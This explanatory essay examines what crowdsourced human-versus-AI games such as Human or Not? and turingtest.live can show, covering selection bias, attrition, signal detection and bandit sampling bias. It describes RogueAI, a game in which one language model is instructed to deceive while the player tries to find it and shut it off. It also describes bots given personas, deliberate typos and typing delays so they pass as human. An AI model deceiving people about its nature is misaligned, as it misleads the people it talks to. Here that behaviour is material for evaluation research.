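# What crowdsourced human-versus-model games can and cannot show about AI

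## Public games between people and AI, and what their scores could mean

A public game is an evaluation of an AI system that anyone may join, usually through a website or a game server. People play against the system, try to tell whether they are talking to it, or judge its answers. The operators count the outcomes, and people often cite these counts as measurements of AI, for example that a program beats most of its human opponents or passes for human half the time.

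Public games differ from ordinary experiments because anyone can join. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) also compared people with models on video games in *AI GAMESTORE*, but they recruited 106 people through Prolific, a service that supplies study participants. Each person played ten randomly assigned games for 120 seconds apiece, and the models played the same games separately. In a public game, players decide whether to join, how often to play and when to leave, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the scores.

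### Four forms and what each one counts

In the most familiar form, people try to beat a model at chess or a strategy video game. Operators report the score as either the share of matches won or a rating such as Elo, the chess system that adjusts for each opponent's strength. Readers can't tell from a 95% win rate alone whether the losers were beginners or professionals.

The identification form descends from Alan Turing's imitation game. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a witness, who may be a person or an AI, and then gives a verdict. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) score each witness by its success rate, the share of its games that ended with a verdict of "human". For an AI witness, this is usually called the pass rate. Some operators instead publish accuracy, the share of verdicts that were correct across human and AI witnesses. A low pass rate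 does not guarantee high accuracy, because a player who calls every witness an AI gives every AI a pass rate of zero but is wrong about every human.

In *RogueAI*, a newer kind of game that Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) put online, the player knows that both partners are language models. The player reads a short case file, questions the two models separately, and chooses one to shut off. One model is instructed to answer truthfully, and the other is allowed to deceive. The score counts the sessions in which the player shut off the deceptive model, not the lies the player caught. Because the deceptive model may also tell the truth when that seems the better tactic, a player can win on a hunch about tone without identifying a single false statement.

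In voting games, a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and picks the one they prefer. The site counts these preferences and usually converts them into a rating and a ranking. The visitor may have no way to check whether either answer is true.

### From a count to a claim

Suppose a website called Stranger Chat pairs each visitor with another visitor or an AI for three minutes of text conversation. At the end, the player says whether the partner was a human or an AI. After a month, the site has 1,000 finished games with AI partners, and players answered "human" in 480 of them. The owners announce a pass rate of 48%, and a newspaper reports that people cannot tell AI from humans.

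"People" here means whoever found the site that month, and "AI" means one model under one set of instructions. The instructions matter enough that Jones and Bergen treated every combination of model, written prompt and temperature (a setting for how random the output is) as a separate witness, 45 in all. Players had three minutes of casual chat, so the results don't show how they would do in an hour's conversation or a month of letters. The headline also leaves out how often players recognised real people. They might have done so nearly every time and still missed half the machines, or they might have done no better than chance overall.

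*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a template for checking claims for this sort of overreach. A well-scoped claim should fit a sentence with blanks for the population and task, the AI condition, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the comparison, and the period of study, followed by a statement of where further evidence would be necessary. The guidelines cover trials of how access to AI affects human performance, but the template adapts easily. For Stranger Chat, the sentence would read, "In three-minute English text chats during one month, visitors to the site took this version of this model, under this prompt, for a human in 48% of games, compared with X% for human partners." The owners published no figure for human partners, so the comparison cannot be completed.

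### Three kinds of validity

When a claim goes beyond its evidence, methodologists classify the error by what failed. Three of their categories cover most of the errors in claims based on public games.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes that ability, the "construct", as theoretical and unobservable, so people can observe only the test results. If the owners of Stranger Chat present 48% as a measure of intelligence, they need to argue that three minutes of small talk draws on intelligence, and that the AI's score did not come from lower-case typing and a few spelling mistakes. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) divides construct validity into smaller checks that apply here. One is content validity, which is whether the task covers all the important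 parts of the ability. Others test whether a score for humanlike conversation correlates with other tests of humanlike conversation, as it should, and not with something unrelated, such as how fast the replies appear.

*Internal validity* concerns whether the credited cause produced the result. Suppose the owners gave their AI a chattier prompt halfway through the month, and its pass rate rose from 36% in the first 500 games to 60% in the second 500. The owners credit the prompt, but if a popular video sent thousands of newcomers to the site that same week, the AI may have faced judges who were easier to fool. Randomly assigning each player to the old or new prompt during the same weeks would rule out that explanation.

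*External validity* is the extent to which a result holds for other people and settings. Visitors to Stranger Chat know they are playing a detection game and are looking for a machine. Someone answering a message on a dating site is not looking for one and might be much easier to fool. They might also be harder to fool, since people who have something to lose may take more care than people playing for three minutes.

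Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another. A perfectly randomised comparison of two prompts can show which one raises the pass rate without showing whether the pass rate measures anything of interest.

### Five ways the score goes wrong

Players choose whether to take part in Stranger Chat, so it may attract people who are unusually good at spotting bots or unusually fond of them. This self-selection damages external validity. In *From Players to Participants*, a review of video games as research tools, Salouhou, Dubourg and colleagues (2026) warn that the bias tends to grow as casual players leave and committed ones stay. If players can also choose which model to face, self-selection damages internal validity too, because each model gets a different group of players.

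A practice effect is a change in performance caused by having played before. Someone on a twentieth round of Stranger Chat has already found out nineteen times whether their guess was right. A model that joins the site late therefore faces tougher judges than one that joined early, which weakens the internal validity of any comparison between them. Steyvers and Benjamin (2019) argue in *The joint contribution of participation and performance to learning functions* that studies of learning on such platforms have to model participation as well as performance, because otherwise weak players leaving can look like players improving.

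Attrition is the loss of players or games before the site records a result. It biases the results when those who leave differ from those who stay. For example, a player who recognizes the AI in twenty seconds and closes the tab never enters a verdict, which raises the AI's pass rate. Random assignment does not protect internal validity from this problem. Zhou and Fishbach (2016) point out in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web* that when people quit one condition more than another, the remaining groups are no longer random.

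Version drift is a change in the model, its prompt or its settings while results are still being recorded under one name. If the company that supplies Stranger Chat's model had updated it silently in mid-month, the same jump from 36% to 60% would have appeared, nobody at the site would have known why, and the published 48% would describe neither version. Version drift weakens internal validity because the score no longer measures a single system. It also weakens external validity because readers cannot know which later version the figure might apply to.

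A study has a missing control when it lacks a comparison group that differs from the tested group only in the factor under study. For Stranger Chat, that group would be human partners in the same chat window with the same time limit. If players also call those humans "human" 48% of the time, they cannot tell the two apart, whereas a rate of 90% would mean they can tell quite well. Without that figure, the owners cannot attribute the AI's 48% to its skill, which is a failure of internal validity.

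### Chance level and the 95% interval

The chance level is the score that blind guessing would produce, and it depends on the format. A player guessing which of two models is the liar will be right half the time, provided the site assigns the roles at random. With three candidates and one liar, the chance level is a third. In voting, 50% means that visitors have no overall preference between the two models. In games played to win, an even record is a sign of equal strength rather than random play, since a program that made random moves at chess would lose nearly every game.

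When players judge a single witness, as at Stranger Chat, 50% is a less reliable reference point than it looks. A player who never reads the messages and guesses "human" three times in ten will give every witness a pass rate of 30%. The pass rate under guessing therefore depends only on how often players answer "human", and a suspicious crowd can push an AI well below 50% without detecting anything. Jones and Bergen raise the opposite problem, that a silent witness could reach 50% because interrogators would have no evidence to judge it by.

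Controls with known answers help with both. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a manipulation check. If players cannot pick out an obviously weak program, a pass rate near 50% for a strong model means very little. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a screening test for people who will judge chess play, in which half of the recorded games have a bot on one side and half have none. Viewers can answer "neither", which is correct for the games between humans, so a viewer who reports a bot in every game will get those wrong.

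Luck enters as well, because a different thousand games would have given a slightly different percentage. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. For a proportion p observed in n games, it is

p ± 1.96·√(p(1−p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between an observed proportion and the underlying rate, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the center that covers 95% of a bell curve. For Stranger Chat, p is 0.48 and n is 1,000, so the standard error is 0.0158 and the interval is about 45% to 51%. If the site could repeat the month many times under identical conditions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the underlying rate. Quadrupling the number of games halves the width of the interval. With 100 games it would have been 38% to 58%, and with 100,000 it would have been 47.7% to 48.3%.

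The formula works badly for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. An AI that fails all ten of its games, for example, gets an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that its failure rate is known exactly. The formula also assumes that the games are independent. If fifty regulars played all 1,000 games between them, their habits would recur throughout the data, and the true uncertainty would probably be considerably larger than three points either way.

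The more serious limit is that the formula uses only p and n, which come from the games the site recorded. It doesn't account for people who never visited the site or games that ended early. Suppose players abandoned another 500 chats with the AI before giving a verdict. If those chats were included, the pass rate would be 32% (480 out of 1,500) if every player had been about to answer "AI", and 65% if every player had been about to answer "human". Both figures are far outside the interval of 45% to 51%. Collecting a hundred times more data with the same rate of quitting would only narrow the interval around 48%.

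More games would not fix the other four problems either. Recruiting more visitors from the same forum still leaves a sample drawn from that forum, and more games by experienced players do not show how novices would judge. Ten thousand further games would still average over a silent model update, and they would not supply the human partners whom the owners left out of their figures. A narrow interval is evidence about random error, but not about cause, meaning or generality, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts precision in a category of its own, statistical conclusion validity.

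### Why researchers use public games anyway

Cost is a large part of the appeal of public games. Salouhou and colleagues compare laboratory testing with *Sea Hero Quest*, a smartphone navigation game that drew about four million players. At fifteen minutes per person, a full-time doctoral student would need 500 years to test that many people, and paying participants €10 each would cost €40 million. The researchers estimate that a custom-built research game costs roughly €50,000 to €300,000. At the top of that range, a game with 100,000 players costs €3 per player to develop, though researchers who use a commercial language model also have to pay for every reply.

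The players are more varied than the students who take part in most psychology lab studies. Salouhou and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of participants in psychology studies come from populations making up 12% of humanity. Games reach a wider range of people, although even *Sea Hero Quest* attracted enough players for analysis in only a couple of African countries. The players are also still limited to volunteers with phones and free time.

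Players can also invent new questions as they go. An interrogator who notices a glib answer can follow it up, whereas a fixed list of test questions stays the same even if the model learns to handle it. Jones and Bergen count this adaptability among the main advantages of interactive tests. People who play to win also have a reason to try hard, which someone clicking through a dull task for a small fee may lack. Some visitors, though, would rather play a joke on their partner than win.

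How much the five problems matter depends on the kind of claim. The owners of Stranger Chat need to know a great deal about who played and who left before they can say that 48% of people would take an AI for a human. One player is enough to show that the AI has a weakness, if that player finds a question that reveals it as an AI every time, however that player came to the site.

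## Human or Not?: 1.5 million players and no baseline

In mid-April 2023, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that develops language models, put a game online that was very similar to the invented Stranger Chat. Human or Not? paired each visitor with another visitor or a bot for two minutes of text chat, then asked which it had been. In *Human or Not?*, Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) count more than 1.5 million players and 10 million conversations in the first month, and call the game the largest Turing-style test up to that time. The original site has since closed. In *What Happened to the Humanornot Original Website?*, Galolo (2026) writes on behalf of a successor with the same format and says the successor is not the same research project.

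### How the game worked

Visitors did not have to register and could play as often as they liked. The site showed them a running count of their correct guesses but no leaderboard. Partners took turns sending messages of up to 100 characters, with 20 seconds for each, so a typical chat had four or five messages from each side. The site accepted only Latin characters and emojis, which was meant to keep the chats in English.

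AI21's team wrote many personas to keep regular players from learning to spot a manner common to all the bots. Maria, a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro, was witty, made spelling mistakes and refused to answer factual questions. Another persona, Moses, wanted company on his journey to the promised land. The personas ran on several language models, including AI21's Jurassic-2, OpenAI's GPT-4 and a Cohere model. The team also gave bots local news and weather, delayed their replies to imitate typing, and programmed some to leave when "offended" or when the chat became repetitive.

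### What the three rates add up to

Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They were right 60% of the time when the partner was a bot and 73% of the time when it was a human. Jannai and colleagues don't say how many games these rates cover, but AI21 Labs (2023) gave the same three rates in a press release and said they came from the first two million conversations. In a later post, when the total had passed 15 million, AI21 Labs still said it had analysed two million. The rates therefore probably come from about a fifth of the widely cited total of 10 million conversations.

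The headline of the press release was that 32% of people can't tell a human from an AI. But 32% is the share of answers that were wrong, and players averaged about seven answers each, so someone who played ten times counted ten times. It also doesn't mean that 32% of answers were random guesses, because random guesses are often right. If every answer had been either certain knowledge or a coin flip, 32% wrong answers would imply that 64% were coin flips.

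The three rates also reveal how many of the partners were bots. If b is the share of guesses that concerned bots, then

0.60b + 0.73(1 − b) = 0.68

which gives b = 0.05/0.13, or about 38%. Since AI21 rounded its figures, the true share could be anywhere from 31% to 46%. At 38%, a player who answered "human" every time without reading a word would have scored 62%. Real players beat that by six points, which is much less impressive than beating a coin by eighteen. At the bottom of the range, with 31% bots, the player who never read anything would have scored 69% and beaten them.

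Jannai and colleagues write elsewhere that participants knew they were facing AI "at least half the time", which doesn't fit the 38% figure. They may have been counting conversations rather than guesses. A chat between two humans produces two guesses and a chat with a bot produces one, so if 56% of conversations included a bot, only 38% of guesses would be about bots.

The share of bots also affects the paper's comparison with a prediction Turing made in 1950. He said that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Jannai and colleagues say their 68% echoes this, though they note that their chats lasted only two minutes. But if AI21 had made one partner in five a bot, the same players with the same skill would have scored 70.4%, above Turing's 70%.

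### Telling bots apart, or just answering "human"

Players judged one partner at a time, as at Stranger Chat, so 50% is the wrong reference point for their 60% accuracy against bots, which the paper describes as not much higher than chance. Players answered "AI" for 27% of the humans they met. If they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have answered "AI" for 27% of the bots too, but they did so for 60%.

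Signal detection theory turns this comparison into two numbers. It assumes that each chat leaves the player with an impression of how bot-like the partner was, and that impressions of humans and of bots form two overlapping bell curves, with the bots' curve further along the scale. The player answers "AI" whenever the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks.

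With bots as the signal, the hit rate H is the share of bots that players called "AI", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of humans that they called "AI". *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the same coding for people judging their teammates. The formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For Human or Not?, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.27) is −0.61, so d′ is about 0.87 and c is about 0.18. A d′ of zero would mean that players could not tell bots from humans at all. The positive c means that they leaned towards answering "human".

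Jannai and colleagues also report rates for players who were unusually polite or rude, and the same formulas show how those players differed.

| Players | Bots called "AI" | Humans called "AI" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 27% | 0.87 | 0.18 |
| Overly polite | 52.2% | 19.1% | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Rude or vulgar | 63.6% | 23.8% | 1.06 | 0.18 |

Polite players caught fewer bots than average because they gave almost everyone the benefit of the doubt. Their d′, which measures how well they could tell humans from bots, was slightly above average. Rude players were better at telling the two apart, perhaps because an insult draws a more revealing reply.

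The bots' pass rate of 40% depends on this lean as much as on the bots. If players had leaned equally far towards "AI", with d′ still at 0.87, the pass rate would have been 27%. Because 62% of partners were human, players would have scored highest by leaning further towards "human" than they did. That would have raised their overall accuracy only to 69%, but it would have raised the bots' pass rate to 54%, which could have been reported as AI fooling most people.

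Neither number shows why players failed to spot some bots. The messages may have contained no clues, or players may have overlooked them. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities using written answers to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. A simple statistical model trained on features such as length, typos and punctuation could tell which of two answers came from a human with 98% accuracy when the other was by GPT-4 and 92.5% when it was by GPT-5. More than 3,800 human judges also did better than chance, but they made much less use of the clues, especially with GPT-5. These accuracies would not carry over to Human or Not? because AI21 told its bots to make typos. But a 40% pass rate does not show that the bots' messages were indistinguishable from human ones.

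### Humans who pretended to be bots

Human or Not? paired some players with other humans, so AI21 could publish the comparison that the owners of Stranger Chat left out. Players judged their partner to be human in 40% of games with bots and 73% of games with humans. However, the way those humans behaved is a problem for the comparison.

Every player in AI21's game was both interrogator and witness. Jones and Bergen, whose own game gave people separate roles, object that human judges had to spend part of their two minutes trying to show they were human, and that 20-second turns ruled out complex questions. They add that without a baseline it is hard to know whether players were even paying attention. A deliberately weak bot would have provided one. If players had also taken ELIZA for a human 35% of the time, the 40% for modern language models would reflect how the players judged more than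 how human the models seemed.

Many people also pretended to be bots because they found it more fun. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human messages. AI21 had expected this and never told players what their partner had guessed, to avoid rewarding successful impersonations, but people did it anyway.

Most players who posed as bots were bad at it. In a random sample of 100,000 conversations, Jannai and colleagues found that partners recognised that 75.3% of the people who used such phrases were human, slightly more than the usual 73%. AI21's post suggests this was because players had learned to read "bot-y" behaviour as a sign of a human clowning around. The people most often mistaken for bots saved replies from real bots in earlier games and sent them to their next partner.

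An impersonator who fools a player adds a false alarm, which makes players look worse at recognising humans than they are. If, for illustration, one human partner in ten impersonated a bot well enough to fool half the players, the false-alarm rate for everyone else would be 24% instead of 27%, and d′ would be 0.95 instead of 0.87. Impersonators also helped real bots to pass, and this effect is harder to correct. Once players know that humans pretend to be bots, a clumsy message is no longer good evidence that the sender is a bot. Jannai and colleagues noticed that when a bot's message made no sense and seemed "too dumb", players often concluded that a human was behind it.

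Under Turing's three-player rules, the human witness should not imitate a machine, because the witness is supposed to help the interrogator get the answer right. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that a witness who does not have to judge anybody gains nothing by imitating a machine.

### Forty per cent of what?

The bots were as mixed as the humans. The 40% pass rate is an average over several language models and many personas, weighted by how often the site assigned each one. The average would also be 40% if the bots passed 20% of the time in half the games and 60% of the time in the other half.

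The paper contains some evidence that results varied widely between bots. Players caught bots that used stock AI phrases 67.9% of the time, but caught vulgar bots only 52.1% of the time. When Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 one of AI21's published prompts in their own game, with different players and rules, it passed in 21% of games. These figures aren't enough to work out a pass rate for GPT-4 or Jurassic-2 in Human or Not?, and the 40% isn't a score for GPT-4 because it also includes the other models' results.

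It isn't clear which models were in the mixture. Jannai and colleagues name Jurassic-2, GPT-4 and Cohere as examples. The Decoder, a technology news site that covered the launch, lists Anthropic's Claude, which the paper does not mention.

### What 1.5 million volunteers are worth

Jannai and colleagues call their results the first "statistically robust" scores for a Turing-like test. With so many games, random error is negligible. If each of the 1.5 million players had made one guess, the 95% interval around 68% would have extended less than a tenth of a percentage point either way. But people chose to play, and the statistician Xiao-Li Meng has worked out how much this kind of self-selection can bias an estimate.

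Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from a population of N people, of whom n end up in the data. Give each person a 1 for joining and a 0 for staying away, and another 1 or 0 for whether they would guess correctly. The gap between the average in the data and the average in the population is then exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is n/N, the fraction of the population that joined, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a proportion p. ρ is the correlation between joining and guessing correctly, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The formula requires no assumption about randomness because it is just another way to write the covariance between joining and guessing correctly, divided by the fraction who joined.

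A random sample of m people has a typical error of about σ/√m. Setting that equal to the error above gives the effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would do equally well:

m ≈ f / ((1 − f)ρ²)

Suppose the 1.5 million players were meant to represent 100 million people, and the correlation was 0.01. The 100 million is a round number for the internet users who might have tried such a game, and nobody has measured the correlation. Under these assumptions, f is 0.015 and the effective sample size is about 152, so the game would have been about as informative as asking 150 randomly chosen people to play once.

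A correlation of 0.01 between joining the game and guessing right would produce an error of just under four percentage points, roughly fifty times the half-width of the 95% interval. If better guessers were keener to join, the population's true score would be about 64% instead of 68%. A small difference in joining rates would be enough to produce this correlation, such as 16 in every 1,000 people who would guess right and 13 in every 1,000 who would guess wrong.

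Election polls give some idea of whether 0.01 is reasonable, because the vote count reveals their error. Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large 2016 survey and supporting Donald Trump. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) found −0.0030 for the survey's 2024 edition after allowing for turnout, even though the pollsters had matched their 60,000 respondents to the adult population. AI21 did no such matching, so a larger value would not be surprising. It could also be smaller, since skill at spotting bots may have little to do with whether someone clicks on a link. At 0.003, the effective sample size would be about 1,700. If the target were a billion people and the correlation stayed at 0.01, the effective sample size would be 15.

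More data from the same site would not settle the matter, because it would include only people who chose to play, with no non-players for comparison. Human or Not? also has no outside result, like an election's, to check its score against. Among the countries with the most players, AI21 reported 71.3% correct guesses in France and 63.5% in India, so the overall score depends on where the game happened to go viral. Language may explain part of the French lead. One of the most popular human messages was "t'as les cramptés?", a reference to a French TikTok dance, and the bots had instructions to speak only English.

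Meng's formula also treats each recorded answer as the player's real judgment, so it doesn't correct for players who click "AI" as a joke. Even a perfectly random sample of the world's population would have included many people who pretended to be bots.

### The game as a repeatable yardstick

Jannai and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They write that a detection game makes people more suspicious than they would be in everyday life, that the time limit forced quick judgements, and that the bots' specially designed features may not carry over to other AI systems. They describe their players as English-speaking people with internet access and an interest in such games. They argue that the game is still a way to track progress because the set-up can be reused as AI improves.

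A biased measure can still show change. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy still shows whether someone has lost weight. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found a similar effect in surveys conducted through Facebook. In India, responses from about 25,000 volunteers a week overestimated the vaccination rate by 37 percentage points on average, which made them no more accurate than a random sample of two people. Effective sample sizes were larger when the researchers estimated changes over time, because some of the bias was the same in successive surveys and cancelled out.

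The bias cancels out only if it stays the same between measurements. Vaccination surveys a week apart ask similar people the same questions. Two runs of Human or Not? a year apart could differ in the countries where people played, the share of bots, the personas and the number of impersonators, and any of these differences would change the score even if AI had not improved. A change in the public's lean would also change the score, as the drop from 40% to 27% in the earlier calculation shows.

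Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, show how much the format can matter. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, a humanlike persona and tested it in two ways. In two-minute chats modelled on AI21's game, 18 of 41 people (44%) identified it correctly. In five-minute games with a human and the model in adjacent windows, 22 of 31 (71%) did. The samples are small, and the longer version also had a quiz on the instructions, a cash bonus for correct answers and a human witness who was trying to help, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

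Some of the improvement with two windows may not come from better detection. Every partner in the short version was the AI, so the 44% is how often people answered "AI". With two windows, one partner has to be the bot, so a general tendency to answer "human" no longer lowers the detection rate. AI21's players had a d′ of 0.87, which by the standard signal detection formula means they would pick the bot out of such a pair 73% of the time, even though they identified only 60% of bots one at a time.

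A measure of this kind is more useful if it tracks d′ on a fixed task with named models. Zhao and colleagues did this with their story answers, asking people to pick the AI's answer from a pair. d′ was 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. This measures progress between two known models, though on short written answers rather than in conversation.

AI21 could have done something similar by keeping a few of its 2023 bots in play, unchanged, alongside newer ones. If players' results against the old bots had shifted, the players or the site must have changed, and AI21 could have adjusted the new bots' scores to account for that. PC Gamer reported the game's return the year after its launch, again with a mixture of models that included Jurassic-2, GPT-4 and Claude.

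## turingtest.live: repeat players, quitting and uneven matching

Jones and Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, opened a public Turing test at turingtest.live in 2023. It had the separate roles and the ELIZA check that Human or Not? lacked, and chats could last five minutes instead of two. But players could return as often as they liked, and the site chose AI opponents more often if they were already winning. Some AI opponents ended up facing mostly newcomers, and others mostly regulars.

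### Five minutes with one witness

The players were unpaid and came through social media, largely from the researchers' own posts. Jones and Bergen think this brought in too many men in their twenties and thirties with postgraduate degrees and an interest in language models.

Each player entered a waiting room, and the site randomly paired them with a person or an AI. When it paired two people, it randomly made one the interrogator and the other the witness. A player paired with an AI was always the interrogator. The interrogator questioned one witness in messages of up to 300 characters and could stop at any point to give a verdict, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and a reason. The site then revealed whether the witness was a person or an AI. In a later format, described in UC San Diego's instructions on the site, the interrogator questions a human and an AI in the same game.

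Most of the AI witnesses ran on GPT-4, with prompts that specified its personality and how badly it should spell. Jones and Bergen gave the prompts names such as Sierra, November and Dragon, and released them in batches. The first version of their paper covers 25 AI witnesses built on language models and 1,810 games by 652 people. The April 2024 version covers 6,845 games by 1,979 people.

The prompts also changed slightly over time. The team updated the list of recent news, gave the witnesses home cities and languages, and rewrote the formula that delayed their replies. So "November" was not exactly the same setup throughout, even if OpenAI never changed the underlying model.

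### Why 2,104 games had to go

Often only one person was online. If the site found no human partner within about 45 seconds, it supplied an AI, so someone playing alone could meet one AI after another. Players told Jones and Bergen that they had begun to assume every witness was an AI. The researchers therefore dropped the 2,104 games (31% of the total) in which the interrogator's previous three games had all been against AIs. They dropped another 11 because the interrogator knew the witness personally, which left 4,730.

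The rule could not remove any of a player's games until they had finished three, so it affected only repeat players. They still supplied a large share of the remaining games. Of all the players, 47% played once and 88% played fewer than four times. Even if every returning player in that 88% had played three games, the other 12%, about 240 people, would have supplied more than a quarter of the games analysed.

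The cut can't have removed all the suspicion, since two AIs in a row may be enough to make a player wary. Regulars also had good reason to lean towards "AI". In the first version of the paper, only 260 of the 1,405 games analysed had a human witness, so a player who always answered "AI" would have been right 81% of the time.

### The pass rates

The best GPT-4 prompt, Dragon, passed in 49.7% of its games. Human witnesses passed in 66%, ELIZA in 22% and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, in 20%. Jones and Bergen's June 2024 abstract gives the same rates. The prompt taken from Human or Not? passed in 21% of its games, but there were only 43 of them, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 33%.

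Dragon's score is close to 50%, but players could tell it from a person slightly better than chance. They called Dragon "AI" 50% of the time and human witnesses "AI" 34% of the time, which gives a d′ of 0.42. They were fairly good at telling ELIZA from a person, with a d′ of 1.18.

ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, did as well as GPT-3.5. It mostly turns the user's own words into questions, so it reveals little and shows none of the eager helpfulness that people associate with chatbots. As in Human or Not?, some players also mistook a bad enough bot for an uncooperative human.

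### Learning, or leaving?

In the first version of the paper, Jones and Bergen found no sign that interrogators became more accurate as they played more games (p = 0.85), but the published abstract reports that accuracy rose with the number of games played. The larger data set may have revealed an effect that was undetectable in the smaller one. Accuracy can also rise with the number of games played even if no individual player improves.

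Suppose 400 people start playing. Half of them are right 70% of the time, the other half are right 55% of the time, and no one improves. The stronger players stay, while half of the remaining weaker players quit after each game.

| Game | Stronger players | Weaker players | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 200 | 62.5% |
| Second | 200 | 100 | 65.0% |
| Third | 200 | 50 | 67.0% |
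| Fourth | 200 | 25 | 68.3% |

The average rises by almost six points in four games and would eventually reach 70%. On a graph, this rise would look like an ordinary learning curve.

Researchers can separate the two causes by following the same people. If they compare each person's second game only with that person's first, the stronger players score 70% both times and the weaker ones 55% both times, so the climb disappears. If the players had been learning, their scores would have been higher in the second game.

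Jones and Bergen used a method that partly separates change within a player from differences between players. For the first version, they fitted a binomial mixed-effects model, which predicts the chance of a correct verdict from the number of games the interrogator has played. It estimates an average trend and lets each player's trend differ from it. If the model also gives each player their own starting level, much of the comparison is between a person's later and earlier games. But a standard model assumes that starting ability is unrelated to how many games someone goes on to play, and the table above shows that the two are closely related. Half the players contributed only one game, so the estimate still depends partly on differences between people. One fix is to add each player's total number of games as a separate term. That term accounts for the difference between people who stay and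 people who leave, so the game number measures change within a person.

Comparing players' earlier and later games can mislead, even if every player is tracked perfectly, when the result of one game affects whether they play another. This could happen on turingtest.live because the site told players whether they had been right. For example, if 100 players are all 60% accurate and never improve, 60 will be right in their first game and 40 will be wrong. Suppose half of those who were right leave, and everyone else plays again. Of the 70 who return, only 30 (43%) were right the first time, but 60% are right in the second game, so they seem to have improved by 17 points. If those who were wrong were more likely to leave, there would be a false decline instead.

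This method also cannot show how much the people who left would have improved. For this reason, *A joint analysis of dropout and learning functions in human decision-making* examines quitting and learning together. It uses almost 10.9 million games of a difficult variant of tic-tac-toe, played by more than 1.2 million people who could stop whenever they liked.

Players who work out that most witnesses are AIs can raise their accuracy by answering "AI" more often. Jones and Bergen repeated their analysis of player characteristics with d′, a measure meant to account for this kind of bias, and got similar results. But they calculated d′ for each player, with a small correction to make the formula work for very few games. Under that correction, anyone whose only game was against an AI gets a d′ of 0.67 for answering "AI" and −0.67 for answering "human", whether or not they read the messages,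 so for these players d′ shows only whether they were right.

Other players may have learned to recognise particular witnesses, since some interrogators said they based their verdict on recognising the persona. This kind of practice would lower the pass rate of a prompt that had been on the site for months, but it would not help anyone spot a new one.

### A rule that rewarded winners

Jones and Bergen used Thompson sampling to pick one of the available witnesses for each game against an AI. This statistical rule gives more games to witnesses that have worked so far while still trying the others, so the witnesses did not all have equal odds of being picked.

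The site counted each witness's wins and losses, weighting each result by the interrogator's confidence in the verdict. It used these counts to form a beta distribution for each witness, which is a curve over the possible pass rates from 0 to 1. The curve is wide for a witness with few games and narrows as the witness plays more. The site drew one random number from each witness's curve and used the witness with the highest number.

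If one prompt had won 4 of 10 games and another 2 of 10, the rule would still give the weaker one about 15% of the next games, because ten games each are too few to be confident which is better. At 40 of 100 and 20 of 100, it would give the weaker one well under 1%. The prompt from Human or Not? had 42 games in the first version of the paper and 43 in the later one, although the total number of games analysed had more than tripled. Either the rule had almost stopped choosing that prompt or the team had retired it.

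This is a sensible way to find a good prompt, but it distorts the scores. Suppose a prompt has a true pass rate of 50% and gets two trial games. If it loses both, the site drops it with a score of 0%. Otherwise it gets eight more. A prompt that won both trials finishes on 60% on average, and one that won a single trial finishes on 50%. The chances of the three outcomes are a quarter, a quarter and a half, so the average final score is

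¼ × 0% + ¼ × 60% + ½ × 50% = 40%

which is ten points too low. Later games dilute a lucky start, while an unlucky start stays on the record because the games stop. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that this happens with a broad family of selection rules and extends the result to Thompson sampling.

The bias is probably small for prompts with hundreds of games. In *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) showed that, for a related family of rules, the bias is roughly as large as the standard error among options tied for best and much smaller for clearly worse options. Their theorems do not cover Thompson sampling. Dragon's score has a standard error of 1.7 points, so it might be a point or two too low if the bias under Thompson sampling is similar.

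Choosing the highest score out of dozens has the opposite effect and tends to overstate the winner's pass rate, because the top score is usually partly due to luck. Dragon played 855 games, so luck can have raised its score only slightly. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) then tested a slightly modified Dragon prompt with paid participants who each played once, and it passed in 54% of games.

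### Dragon's newcomers and November's regulars

Uneven matching was a bigger problem for the comparison between prompts. Of Dragon's 855 games, 709 (83%) were the interrogator's first. For November, another GPT-4 prompt, the figure was 87 of 446 (20%).

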